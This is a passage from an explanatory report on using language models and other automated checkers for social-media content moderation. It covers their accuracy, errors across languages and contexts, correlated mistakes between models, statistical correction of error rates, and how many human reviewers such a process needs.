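All four of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and the first two labellers agreed with a kappa of 0.81. They then compared the models with the labels that Bluesky had applied. Bluesky uses software to label pornography and graphic images, and human moderators to label rudeness, intolerance and threats.

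These results are for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

The models found far more of the harmful posts than Bluesky's working system, which included people, but they also raised false alarms, which Bluesky's system did not. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were harmful, so a few more or fewer could noticeably change these figures. A second set of 1,000 posts gives firmer evidence. These posts resembled ones Bluesky had labelled, but Bluesky had not labelled them. The researchers judged 34.6% of them harmful. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of those, and 80% of the posts it flagged were harmful.

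In a study cited in *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024), an early version of ChatGPT was also more accurate on most tasks than crowd workers, who are paid amateurs. But a test like the one on Bluesky can't show that a model is better than the people who wrote the labels, because it counts every disagreement with their labels as a mistake.

Some apparent misreadings happen because the model hasn't been given the detailed rules. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short definitions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged far too much. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Including these details should matter even more on other platforms, since Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is more than 26,000.

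Specialised training can make a model worse at this job. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Meta's Llama 4 trained to spot unsafe requests and answers in conversations with AI systems. On the random Bluesky posts it scored an F1 of 0.14, against 0.44 for the ordinary Llama 4. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its score only to 0.24. Small models, which a platform could most easily afford to run on every post, also remain unreliable. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of how dependable language models are as moderators, GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content and did worse overall than Qwen2.5-32B, an older model that anyone can download.

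### Other languages

A checker may judge content much better in one language than in another. In Saffari and Pierri's test, only Gemini had a kappa above 0.17 on the videos from Sweden, and two models did no better than chance when given only text. TikTok also had fewer people to catch such errors in Swedish, with about 98 Swedish-speaking moderators in 2023 and 2024, compared with about 620 for French.

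Yet Gemini's kappa was higher in Sweden than in France. With about 100 videos per country, either result could be partly due to chance. The test is also weaker evidence about language than it seems, because most of the videos weren't in the local language. When the Swedish accounts only scrolled, 48% of the videos they saw were in English and about 10% were in Swedish.

Swedish also has plenty of text for training, and the gaps are likely to be larger for languages with less. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and even worse in other languages. That version of ChatGPT is now old, and the models in the Bluesky test may have narrowed the gap. But neither test shows how well a 2026 model judges a post in Amharic or Burmese, so a platform that wants to rely on one would have to measure its errors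 in each language separately.

### When the deciding facts are not in the post

Huang borrows the example "William is such a Cheesehead" from another study. An American might take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin football team, while a Dutch reader might recognise a slur from the Second World War. Even a model with a perfect command of English would have to guess whether the sentence was an insult unless it had information about who was speaking and to whom.

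The Bluesky test had models judge each post on its own. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that whether a reply is rude can depend on the conversation before it. Their results therefore show how well models judge a post by itself, which is only part of a moderator's job.

A well-documented mistake about context began in October 2020, when a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) had set up to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook's rules also applied to Instagram and expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness. The Board overturned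 the removal on 28 January 2021, as recorded in Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

The Board saw the mistake as an example of how poorly automated systems understand context. A classifier that looks only for nudity can't determine why somebody posted a photograph of a breast. In this case, the words "Breast Cancer" at the top left of the picture, in Portuguese, gave the reason, but Facebook's systems failed to recognise them. The mistake was therefore partly a failure to read text, and Facebook could reduce such mistakes by improving how its systems read text in images.

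It did so in July 2021. In one 30-day period in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that Instagram would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. That figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers allowed.

A checker can't determine other facts about a medical photograph from the image alone, such as whether the patient agreed to its publication. The Board saw no sign that anyone in the Brazilian post had objected, but a checker would need information from outside the post to confirm that nobody had.

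### Giving the checker more context

Platforms can supply some of the missing facts, such as the conversation around a post, the local rules or earlier decisions on similar posts, but the results so far are mixed. *PluRule* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of a community's own rules a comment breaks, if any. It covers 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities, in nine languages. GPT-5.2, an older model than the one in the Bluesky test, did only slightly better than a trivial baseline, and extra context improved the models' results only a little. The models did better on common rules, such as those on civility, than on unusual local ones.

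Reddit is nevertheless introducing such a tool, Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rules. Moderators choose whether it flags or removes the post, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities by August 2026. If the tool has the same weakness as the models in *PluRule*, automatic removal would be safest for rules that most communities share.

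Past decisions can help some checkers. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read written rules as a language model does but return only a choice or a probability. They gave each model the five most similar earlier cases. Jev generally became better at identifying the exact rule a post broke. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

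Majumdar and colleagues found that their models flagged too many posts when given the labelled examples most similar to the post under review, and did better with typical examples of each label. This is possibly because only about one in ten examples was a safe post. A model given many similar posts labelled "rude" may label the new one rude too.

Information about the speaker is harder to use safely. A checker needs it to recognise a reclaimed slur, because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. But Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity could flip a model's verdict on whether a text was hateful, and that how often this happened varied between ethnic groups. Larger models were more consistent. Some flips may be correct, as with a reclaimed slur, while others would mean that the checker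 is stricter with one group. A platform would also have to record or guess its users' ethnicity, religion or sexuality, which many people would reasonably object to.

### When people disagree

Moderators who know their community well still disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million actions by the moderators of 24 Reddit communities over the five years to November 2022. In about one in seven cases, one moderator approved a post or comment and another removed it.

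Nearly half of these disputes involved an automated moderator, which might have removed a comment because of a single word before a person restored it. The rest involved only people. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but 5% of the undisputed ones, probably because it depends on whether the author is sincere. Most of the communities discussed politics or other controversial subjects, so the rate of disputes could be lower elsewhere on Reddit.

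Language models matched the final decision less often in disputed cases. However, the researchers treated the last moderator's action as the correct answer, and in a dispute that action may only show who acted last. A model that agreed with the first moderator's decision would count as wrong, even if half the team would have supported that decision.

The Bluesky researchers ran into the same problem. Two of them judged which model had made the better decision on posts where Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed. Their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original labels. Some of the drop is unsurprising, because these posts were unusually difficult and the researchers could also answer "both" or "neither". But they disagreed even though they knew the policy well and were reading the same posts. One post made a crude remark about Christ, which Gemma labelled intolerant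 and Qwen labelled rude. One researcher accepted both answers and the other preferred Gemma's.

Users disagree too. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a test in which 17 people without technical training audited Google's Perspective tool. Each person rated about 20 comments for toxicity. Software called IndieLabel then predicted how that person would rate a much larger set and showed where Perspective's scores differed from those predictions. An audit took about half an hour.

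The 17 auditors found problems that experts already knew about, and some that experts had missed. For instance, Perspective flagged too many comments that discussed race or sexual assault or used reclaimed slurs. Where the auditors agreed, Google had a clear reason to change the tool. But they disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when people used it as an insult, while others thought the word didn't belong in their community at all. Even with more training data, Google would have to decide which of them to follow.

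### When models disagree

Like people, automated checkers can disagree about the same content, so a platform's results depend on which checker it buys. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences built from templates. Each hateful sentence combined one of 125 groups with one of 55 hostile phrases, and some added a call to action. The systems included moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models and Perspective.

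On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. Scores differed even more for slurs in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 and those of OpenAI's moderation service between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude seems to have treated the word itself as harmful, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the rest of the sentence. People also disagree about whether a slur is harmful even in a positive sentence.

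Differences in scores overstate the disagreement somewhat. OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so the two can score a sentence differently and still make the same decision. Perspective measures toxicity, which isn't quite the same as hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition each would use.

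A shared policy may remove much of this variation. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both had Bluesky's full rules, they usually chose the same label. They scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, for posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and higher for the other posts. Those tests used different models and real posts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even so, an easy first step for any platform would be to define hate speech in writing before it compares checkers.

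Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to even out their differences. That could reduce random errors, but it isn't a substitute for consulting people. *xList-Hate* (2026) summarises research that found people's judgements of hate speech vary with their background and group membership, while a model's biases come from its training data and how its developer tuned it. Models with similar training could therefore agree on an answer that most of the people affected would reject.

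### Accuracy and legitimacy

Huang argues that researchers have concentrated too much on accuracy. A platform decides what billions of people may publish, without an election or a constitution to authorise it, so it also needs legitimacy: its users must have good reason to accept its decisions. Huang gives four reasons why accuracy isn't enough:

- Reasonable people disagree about some posts, so no checker can get every decision right.
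- A high average can hide an unfair distribution of errors. A system that is 99.99% accurate would still be worrying if most of its mistakes affected one minority.
- Easy and hard cases need different treatment. Users want easy cases decided correctly, quickly and openly. In hard cases they need good reasons and a chance to take part.
- Moderation is part of how a platform governs its users, who care about how it treats them as well as about the result.

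Huang defines a case as hard if its facts are unclear, the rule is vague, two rules conflict or a rule's wording defeats its purpose. For example, Facebook once applied a ban on "support" or "praise" for dangerous people to remove a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi minister Joseph Goebbels. The Oversight Board found that the rule gave no examples of what either word meant. Facebook also removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Its rule against child nudity conflicted with the value of showing what happened in the war, and the company later restored the picture.

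The breast cancer case supports Huang's main point. Facebook restored the post in December 2020 and argued that the Board should drop the case because nobody still disagreed about the result. It also asked the Board to judge the outcome and not the method. These arguments would have been strong if accuracy were all that mattered, but the Board rejected them because the post had missed the whole October campaign and the user had a right to be heard and to receive a full explanation. The Board recommended that Facebook tell people when software has removed their posts and let them appeal to a person.

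The same case also shows a weakness in Huang's division between easy and hard cases. The written exception clearly covered the post, so this was an easy case, and Huang asks only for accuracy, speed and transparency in easy cases. Instagram told the user which guidelines the post supposedly broke, but the notice was misleading, and the user needed a proper explanation as much as anyone in a hard case would. People can't know that a checker has made an obvious mistake until someone examines its reasons.

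The easy cases also have to be sorted from the hard ones. Huang suggests that language models could do this, but then hard cases would reach human reviewers only if the models recognized them as hard. A classifier that mislabels a medical photograph with high confidence would treat it as an easy case and not send it for review.

Huang may also overstate how common hard cases are. One piece of evidence that they are common is that 26 of the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years included a dissent. But the Court mostly chooses cases that have already divided lower courts. Reddit's one case in seven is a better guide to everyday moderation, and even that comes from unusually argumentative communities. Huang accepts that most cases are easy, which is a good reason to keep improving accuracy. If a checker finds 67% of harmful posts instead of 12%, many people will see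 fewer threats and less abuse, which a fair appeals process can't achieve.

Accuracy still matters when errors are uneven, but it needs to be measured more carefully. A platform can report its error rates for each language and group, and such a report should reveal differences like those Malik and colleagues found.

Huang sees more promise in using language models to explain decisions. A study Huang cites found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have posts removed later. But a model can produce a plausible explanation for either answer. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the same policy. Gemma would quote the definition of rudeness and label a post rude, while Qwen would quote the exceptions and label it safe. The two researchers who compared these justifications agreed only weakly on which was better (kappa = 0.25).

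The rule a model cites may not be what produced its decision. Keydar, Mor and colleagues argue in *Bending the Rules* (2026) that language models in effect generate "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary oversight. A fluent explanation that quotes the policy may make a decision easier for a user to accept, even if the model would have defended the opposite decision just as well.

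## Measuring a checker's errors and the mistakes two algorithms share

Auditors can measure a checker's error rates by comparing its verdicts with labels from people. To find what the checker misses, people must also label items it didn't flag. A second checker can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but usually fewer than its accuracy would suggest, because automated checkers tend to make mistakes on the same items.

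### Labelling a random sample

To validate a checker, an auditor draws a random sample from all the items, flagged or not, and people label each one. The auditor then calculates recall from the items labelled as rule-breaking and specificity from the rest. The labellers shouldn't see the checker's verdict first, because it can influence theirs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether recommended items were really in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form had this weakness.

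Labelling only the flagged items is cheaper, but it doesn't show how many rule-breaking items the checker missed. If a checker flags 1,000 posts and people confirm 950 of them, its precision is 95%. Its recall would also be 95% if it missed 50 rule-breaking posts, but 16% if it missed 5,000.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports a search for such misses. Researchers hand-checked 289 posts that Bluesky had not labeled and that passed the closest available version of its automatic rules, and they judged 36 (12%) unsafe. In some cases the system had no rule for that category of image. The researchers had picked posts that resembled known harmful ones, so the rate among all unflagged posts is probably much lower.

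When violations are rare, a random sample must be large to contain enough of them. To measure a recall of around 90% to within three percentage points, an auditor needs about 380 rule-breaking items. If 0.5% of items break the rule, people would have to label about 77,000 to find that many. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends using a classifier to sort items into groups, sampling more heavily from the groups likely to contain violations, and then weighting the results to match the platform as a whole.

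Pinterest does something similar every day, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item is more likely to enter the sample if many people saw it or if a safety model gave it a high risk score. This raised the share of rule-breaking items in the samples by 6 to 11 times. An item with ten times the chance of selection counts for a tenth as much in the result. A widely seen violation with a low risk score rarely enters the sample and counts heavily when it does, so one such item can noticeably change that day's estimate.

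A language model labels Pinterest's samples at about 95% lower cost than people do. Before using the model for a new policy, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority of three human labels per item. Afterwards, Pinterest keeps sending a random part of each sample to people.

Appeals and user reports provide some evidence of errors without any sampling. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta staff, treats each successful appeal as an admitted mistake. If a platform reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals on appeal, and those reversals are correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because many people never appeal.

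Reports set a similar limit on recall. If the platform correctly removed 1,000,000 posts and later confirmed reports about 140,000 others it had left up, its recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88%. But a lack of appeals or reports doesn't show that a checker works well. Appeals also mostly concern posts the platform acted on, so even many appeals reveal little about misses. In the EU, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission.

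### The figures platforms publish

Platforms in the EU have had to collect data for a common reporting template since 1 July 2025, under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. The template asks for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the platforms' own figures:

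| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's checkers miss almost half of the violations, but their accuracy can still round to 100% because violations are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, a checker that finds 52 of them and wrongly flags two other posts is 99.995% accurate.

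The recall figures are hard to compare because the template doesn't set a single method for calculating them. TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision in the table. If "violating content" means content that TikTok eventually caught, posts that both its software and its moderators missed wouldn't lower its recall.

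### Correcting an observed rate

An auditor who knows a checker's recall and specificity can correct the rate of harmful content it reports. The observed rate is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

Observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. Suppose a checker with 70% recall flags 30% of the videos in a feed:

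- With 85% specificity: (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.55 = 27%
- With 75% specificity: (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.45 = 11%

A difference of ten points in specificity more than halves the estimate. At 70% specificity the estimate would be zero, and below that it would be negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on only three labels.

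*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If recall and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The correction also can't reveal harm when the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge with a recall of about 20% and found that in one test it reported no defects, so there was nothing to correct. If a judge that weak flagged one case in ten, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed recall and specificity.

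For rare content, false alarms distort the observed rate more than misses do. If 0.1% of views go to harmful content and the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the reported rate is nearly double the true one. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate on reducing false alarms. Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected rate internally and applies the correction formula when the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the rate it is measuring.

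Saffari and Pierri used a simpler, rough correction in their TikTok audit. They multiplied each country's rate by precision divided by recall, which changed the order of countries for one age group.

A checker can estimate the overall rate well and still get many individual verdicts wrong. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only four percentage points too low. That would be accurate enough for some audits, but it wouldn't help someone whose post was misjudged.

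### When two checkers miss the same posts

Running two checkers and acting on a flag from either one should catch more of the harmful posts, though the platform also gets both sets of false alarms. If each checker misses 10% of harmful posts and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those posts (10% × 10%) will get past both.

If their mistakes are correlated, the joint miss rate is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for shared errors. For two miss rates, p and q, it is:

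Joint miss rate = p × q + correlation × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

When both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 harmful posts, of which the first checker misses 100:

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Posts the second checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63 |
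| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

Shared training data can cause this correlation. If two checkers learn from the same text, in which a minority's name often appears beside abuse, both may treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found a similar pattern in commercial moderation services, which relied heavily on words that name a group. Every service tested except Google's Perspective misclassified certain neutral sentences containing these words as hate speech.

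Shared labels can have the same effect. If the people who label the training examples mistake a dialect expression for an insult, every checker trained on those labels will learn the mistake. If the same people also label the test set, the test will count the mistake as correct. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a shared misreading of the policy can both raise the audited precision and reduce successful appeals, so neither measure would reveal the problem.

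Developers also build many checkers by adapting the same base model or closely related ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text model, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A recommender and its checker could share mistakes in this way if the platform used the same model to analyse videos for both.

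### How often language models share mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |

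Models from the same company agreed more often, by about seven percentage points in the Hugging Face data and two in the Helm data. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

These percentages aren't correlations, so they can't be used in the joint miss formula. They also wouldn't be useful for checkers that only answer yes or no, because two such checkers that are both wrong always give the same answer.

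A follow-up by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did measure the correlation. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

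For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel.

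Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped. Even a unanimous panel was wrong about 9% of the time, so a platform that sent human reviewers only the posts on which its models disagreed would miss those mistakes.

Kohli's result may overstate the problem for ordinary moderation. People disagreed at least moderately on two thirds of the items, and the study counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. The task also wasn't moderation, and the correlation between errors could be higher or lower there.

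### Tuning a recommender to satisfy its checker

A checker becomes less informative when a company uses it to train the recommender. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose harmful posts receive 1,000 of every 100,000 views, and the checker detects 900 of these. The company then trains the recommender to reduce flagged views while keeping people engaged. The recommender shows far fewer of the flagged posts, but some users still respond to that kind of material, so it shows them more of the harmful posts that the checker misses. The result might look like this:

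| Harmful views | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Missed | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 |
| Recall | 90% | 18% |

In this invented example, the checker's count of harmful views falls by 90% after the tuning, but the actual number falls by 51%. The tuning has done some good, but the checker's old error rates no longer apply. An auditor who assumed that recall was still 90% would estimate that 100 harmful views remained, when there were 490. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the training rewards any change that lowers the checker's count.

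Published accuracy figures can become misleading in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the EU template lets a platform define accuracy as the share of its decisions that users didn't overturn on appeal. The platform could then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. More generally, platforms under audit and people who post content may both adapt once they know what a test measures.

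### Drift

A checker can also get worse without any tuning, because language and events change. People invent new insults, ordinary words take on hostile meanings, and a war or an election produces claims that weren't in the training data. The policy may change too, so a label that was right last year is now wrong.

Drift in a checker's recall is easy to mistake for a change in the amount of harmful content. If 5,000 posts in every million are harmful and recall falls from 90% to 60%, the number of posts the checker correctly flags falls from 4,500 to 3,000. Harmful content would appear to have dropped by a third, although the amount hasn't changed.

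A checker that uses a language model may change when the model's developer updates it. Dobi and colleagues found that recall varied by more than ten percentage points between models, so they recommend staying on a fixed version where possible and testing every update against expert labels. When Pinterest's measured rate moves sharply, its staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send those that most affect the result to experts.

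### Reducing shared mistakes

There is only weak evidence that buying the second checker from a different company reduces shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, mostly reading each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

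One reason is that a more independent checker may also be less accurate. In the earlier example, two checkers that each missed 10% of harmful posts, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, jointly missed 6.4%. If the platform replaces one with a checker that misses 20%, and the correlation falls to 0.4, the joint miss rate rises to 6.8% (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12).

Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims accepted by both algorithms ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs they tested. A platform would therefore do better to measure this rate for each possible pair than to assume that algorithms from different companies make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on almost every question both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Likewise, a legally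 independent auditor's checker may make the same mistakes as the platform's algorithm.

Combining weak checkers isn't enough even if their mistakes are independent. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two models built to detect unsafe content, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. If their misses were independent, both models would miss the same 17% of harmful items. With the average correlation that Kohli found, both would miss 27%.

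Training the checkers on different data addresses the cause more directly, but this is difficult because most large models are trained on overlapping collections of web text. Using different labels or policies is easier. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two safety models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed with a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy and put more weight on privacy and intellectual property, agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. But some of that disagreement arises because Llama Guard checks for different kinds of content, which doesn't help a platform that wants a second opinion on hate speech.

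Fresh human labels are more promising because people's mistakes seem to be less alike. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favoured people, since the correct answer was whatever most of them had chosen. New labels will repeat old mistakes if the labellers come from the same team and follow the same flawed guidance, so some labellers should come from outside the team, including speakers of the dialects and languages that the checker handles worst.

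Gorbett and colleagues tried to find shared mistakes without labels by giving models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and it is hard to apply to social media posts because few have an exact opposite. The researchers also trained a detector to find shared mistakes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored up to 0.82 on familiar data but only about 0.65 on new datasets.

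Rotating the test set makes it harder to tune a recommender or a checker to known examples, and including recent posts helps reveal drift. However, the score may fall after a rotation because the new examples are harder. An auditor can keep some of the old examples for comparison and replace the rest, as long as the people who tune the systems see neither group. According to Agarwal and colleagues, varied evaluators and refreshed test sets reduce shared blind spots but don't eliminate them.

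Pinterest also keeps the model that measures harmful content separate from the models that enforce its rules, and it does not act against posts based on the measurement model's labels. This reduces the pressure that could distort the measure, although a company would bring some of that pressure back if it gave its recommender team a target based on the measure.

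## Where human reviewers enter the process

People can make decisions at six points in the process, but they decide what happens to an individual post only when reviewing uncertain items or hearing appeals. The table shows rough counts for a large platform.

| Decision | What the person sees | What they can change | How many decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Example posts, complaints, legal advice | What counts as a violation | Dozens of clauses, with a few revisions a year |
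| Setting thresholds | Error rates at different scores | Which items the platform withholds, demotes or sends to a person | Hundreds |
| Labelling samples | One item and the policy, ideally without the checker's verdict | Error estimates and training data, but not the post | Thousands per test |
| Reviewing uncertain items | One item, perhaps with its score and the account's history | Whether the platform recommends, demotes or removes that item | Up to millions a day |
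| Hearing appeals | The item, the first decision and the user's objection | Whether that decision stands | Thousands a day or more |
| Approving changes to the recommender | Test results for the old and new versions | What every user is likely to see | Hundreds a year |

Human reviewers' rarer decisions usually affect more people. Adding an exception for medical photographs to the policy can change the outcome for every such photograph, provided the checker applies the exception correctly. A successful appeal restores only one photograph, and the checker will repeat the mistake unless the case also reaches the people who maintain it.

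A platform with separate thresholds for demoting and withholding posts, for each of 20 rules in each of 15 languages, has 600 thresholds to set. The people who choose them see error rates and may never look at a post.

Appeals come last, and they depend on users knowing that something happened to their post. *The Online Safety Act is Coming for Livestreaming*, from the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, argues that people rarely appeal, because doing so is a burden, and that a successful appeal may come too late to matter.

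### The capacity sum

Suppose a platform receives 100 million new items a day and one person can review 500 of them.

- Reviewing everything: 100,000,000 / 500 = 200,000 people a day
- Reviewing a flagged 1%: 1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 people a day

Even the smaller figure is optimistic. A reviewer who judges 500 items in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each, even without breaks, which is too little time to watch a three-minute video to the end. If staff work five days a week, the platform needs 2,800 reviewers to have 2,000 at work every day, or 5,600 if two people judge each item.

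The number of reviewers depends heavily on the threshold for sending items to them. This table uses the invented error rates from the earlier threshold example, with 100 million items of which 500,000 break a rule:

| Threshold | Items sent to people | Reviewers needed | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,465,000 | 10,930 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 1,445,000 | 2,890 | 50,000 |
| High | 399,500 | 799 | 200,000 |

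Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes 2,091 more reviewers and catches 150,000 more violations a day, or about 72 per added reviewer. Lowering it from middle to low takes another 8,040 reviewers and catches only 40,000 more, or about five per added reviewer. Those reviewers spend the rest of their time on harmless posts. These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

A platform that chooses the middle threshold but has enough staff to review only a million items a day will fall behind by 445,000 items a day. After a week, more than three million items will be waiting. The platform then has to raise the threshold, let software decide more cases, or choose which items people review first.

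### Choosing what people review

A platform can let software handle the clear cases at both ends of the scale and send reviewers the items in the middle, where the checker is least sure. How wide the middle should be depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often reviewers are wrong.

For an item with probability p of breaking a rule, the expected cost of the better automatic decision is the smaller of these two amounts:

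- Leave it up: p × cost of a missed violation
- Remove it: (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful removal

Suppose a missed violation does 4 units of harm, a wrongful removal does 1, and a review takes staff time equivalent to 0.1. Suppose also that reviewers get 10% of items wrong, whether or not the item breaks a rule.

| Probability of a violation | Cost of automatic decision | Cost of human review | Better choice |
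|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.21 | Leave it up automatically |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.26 | Send it to a person |
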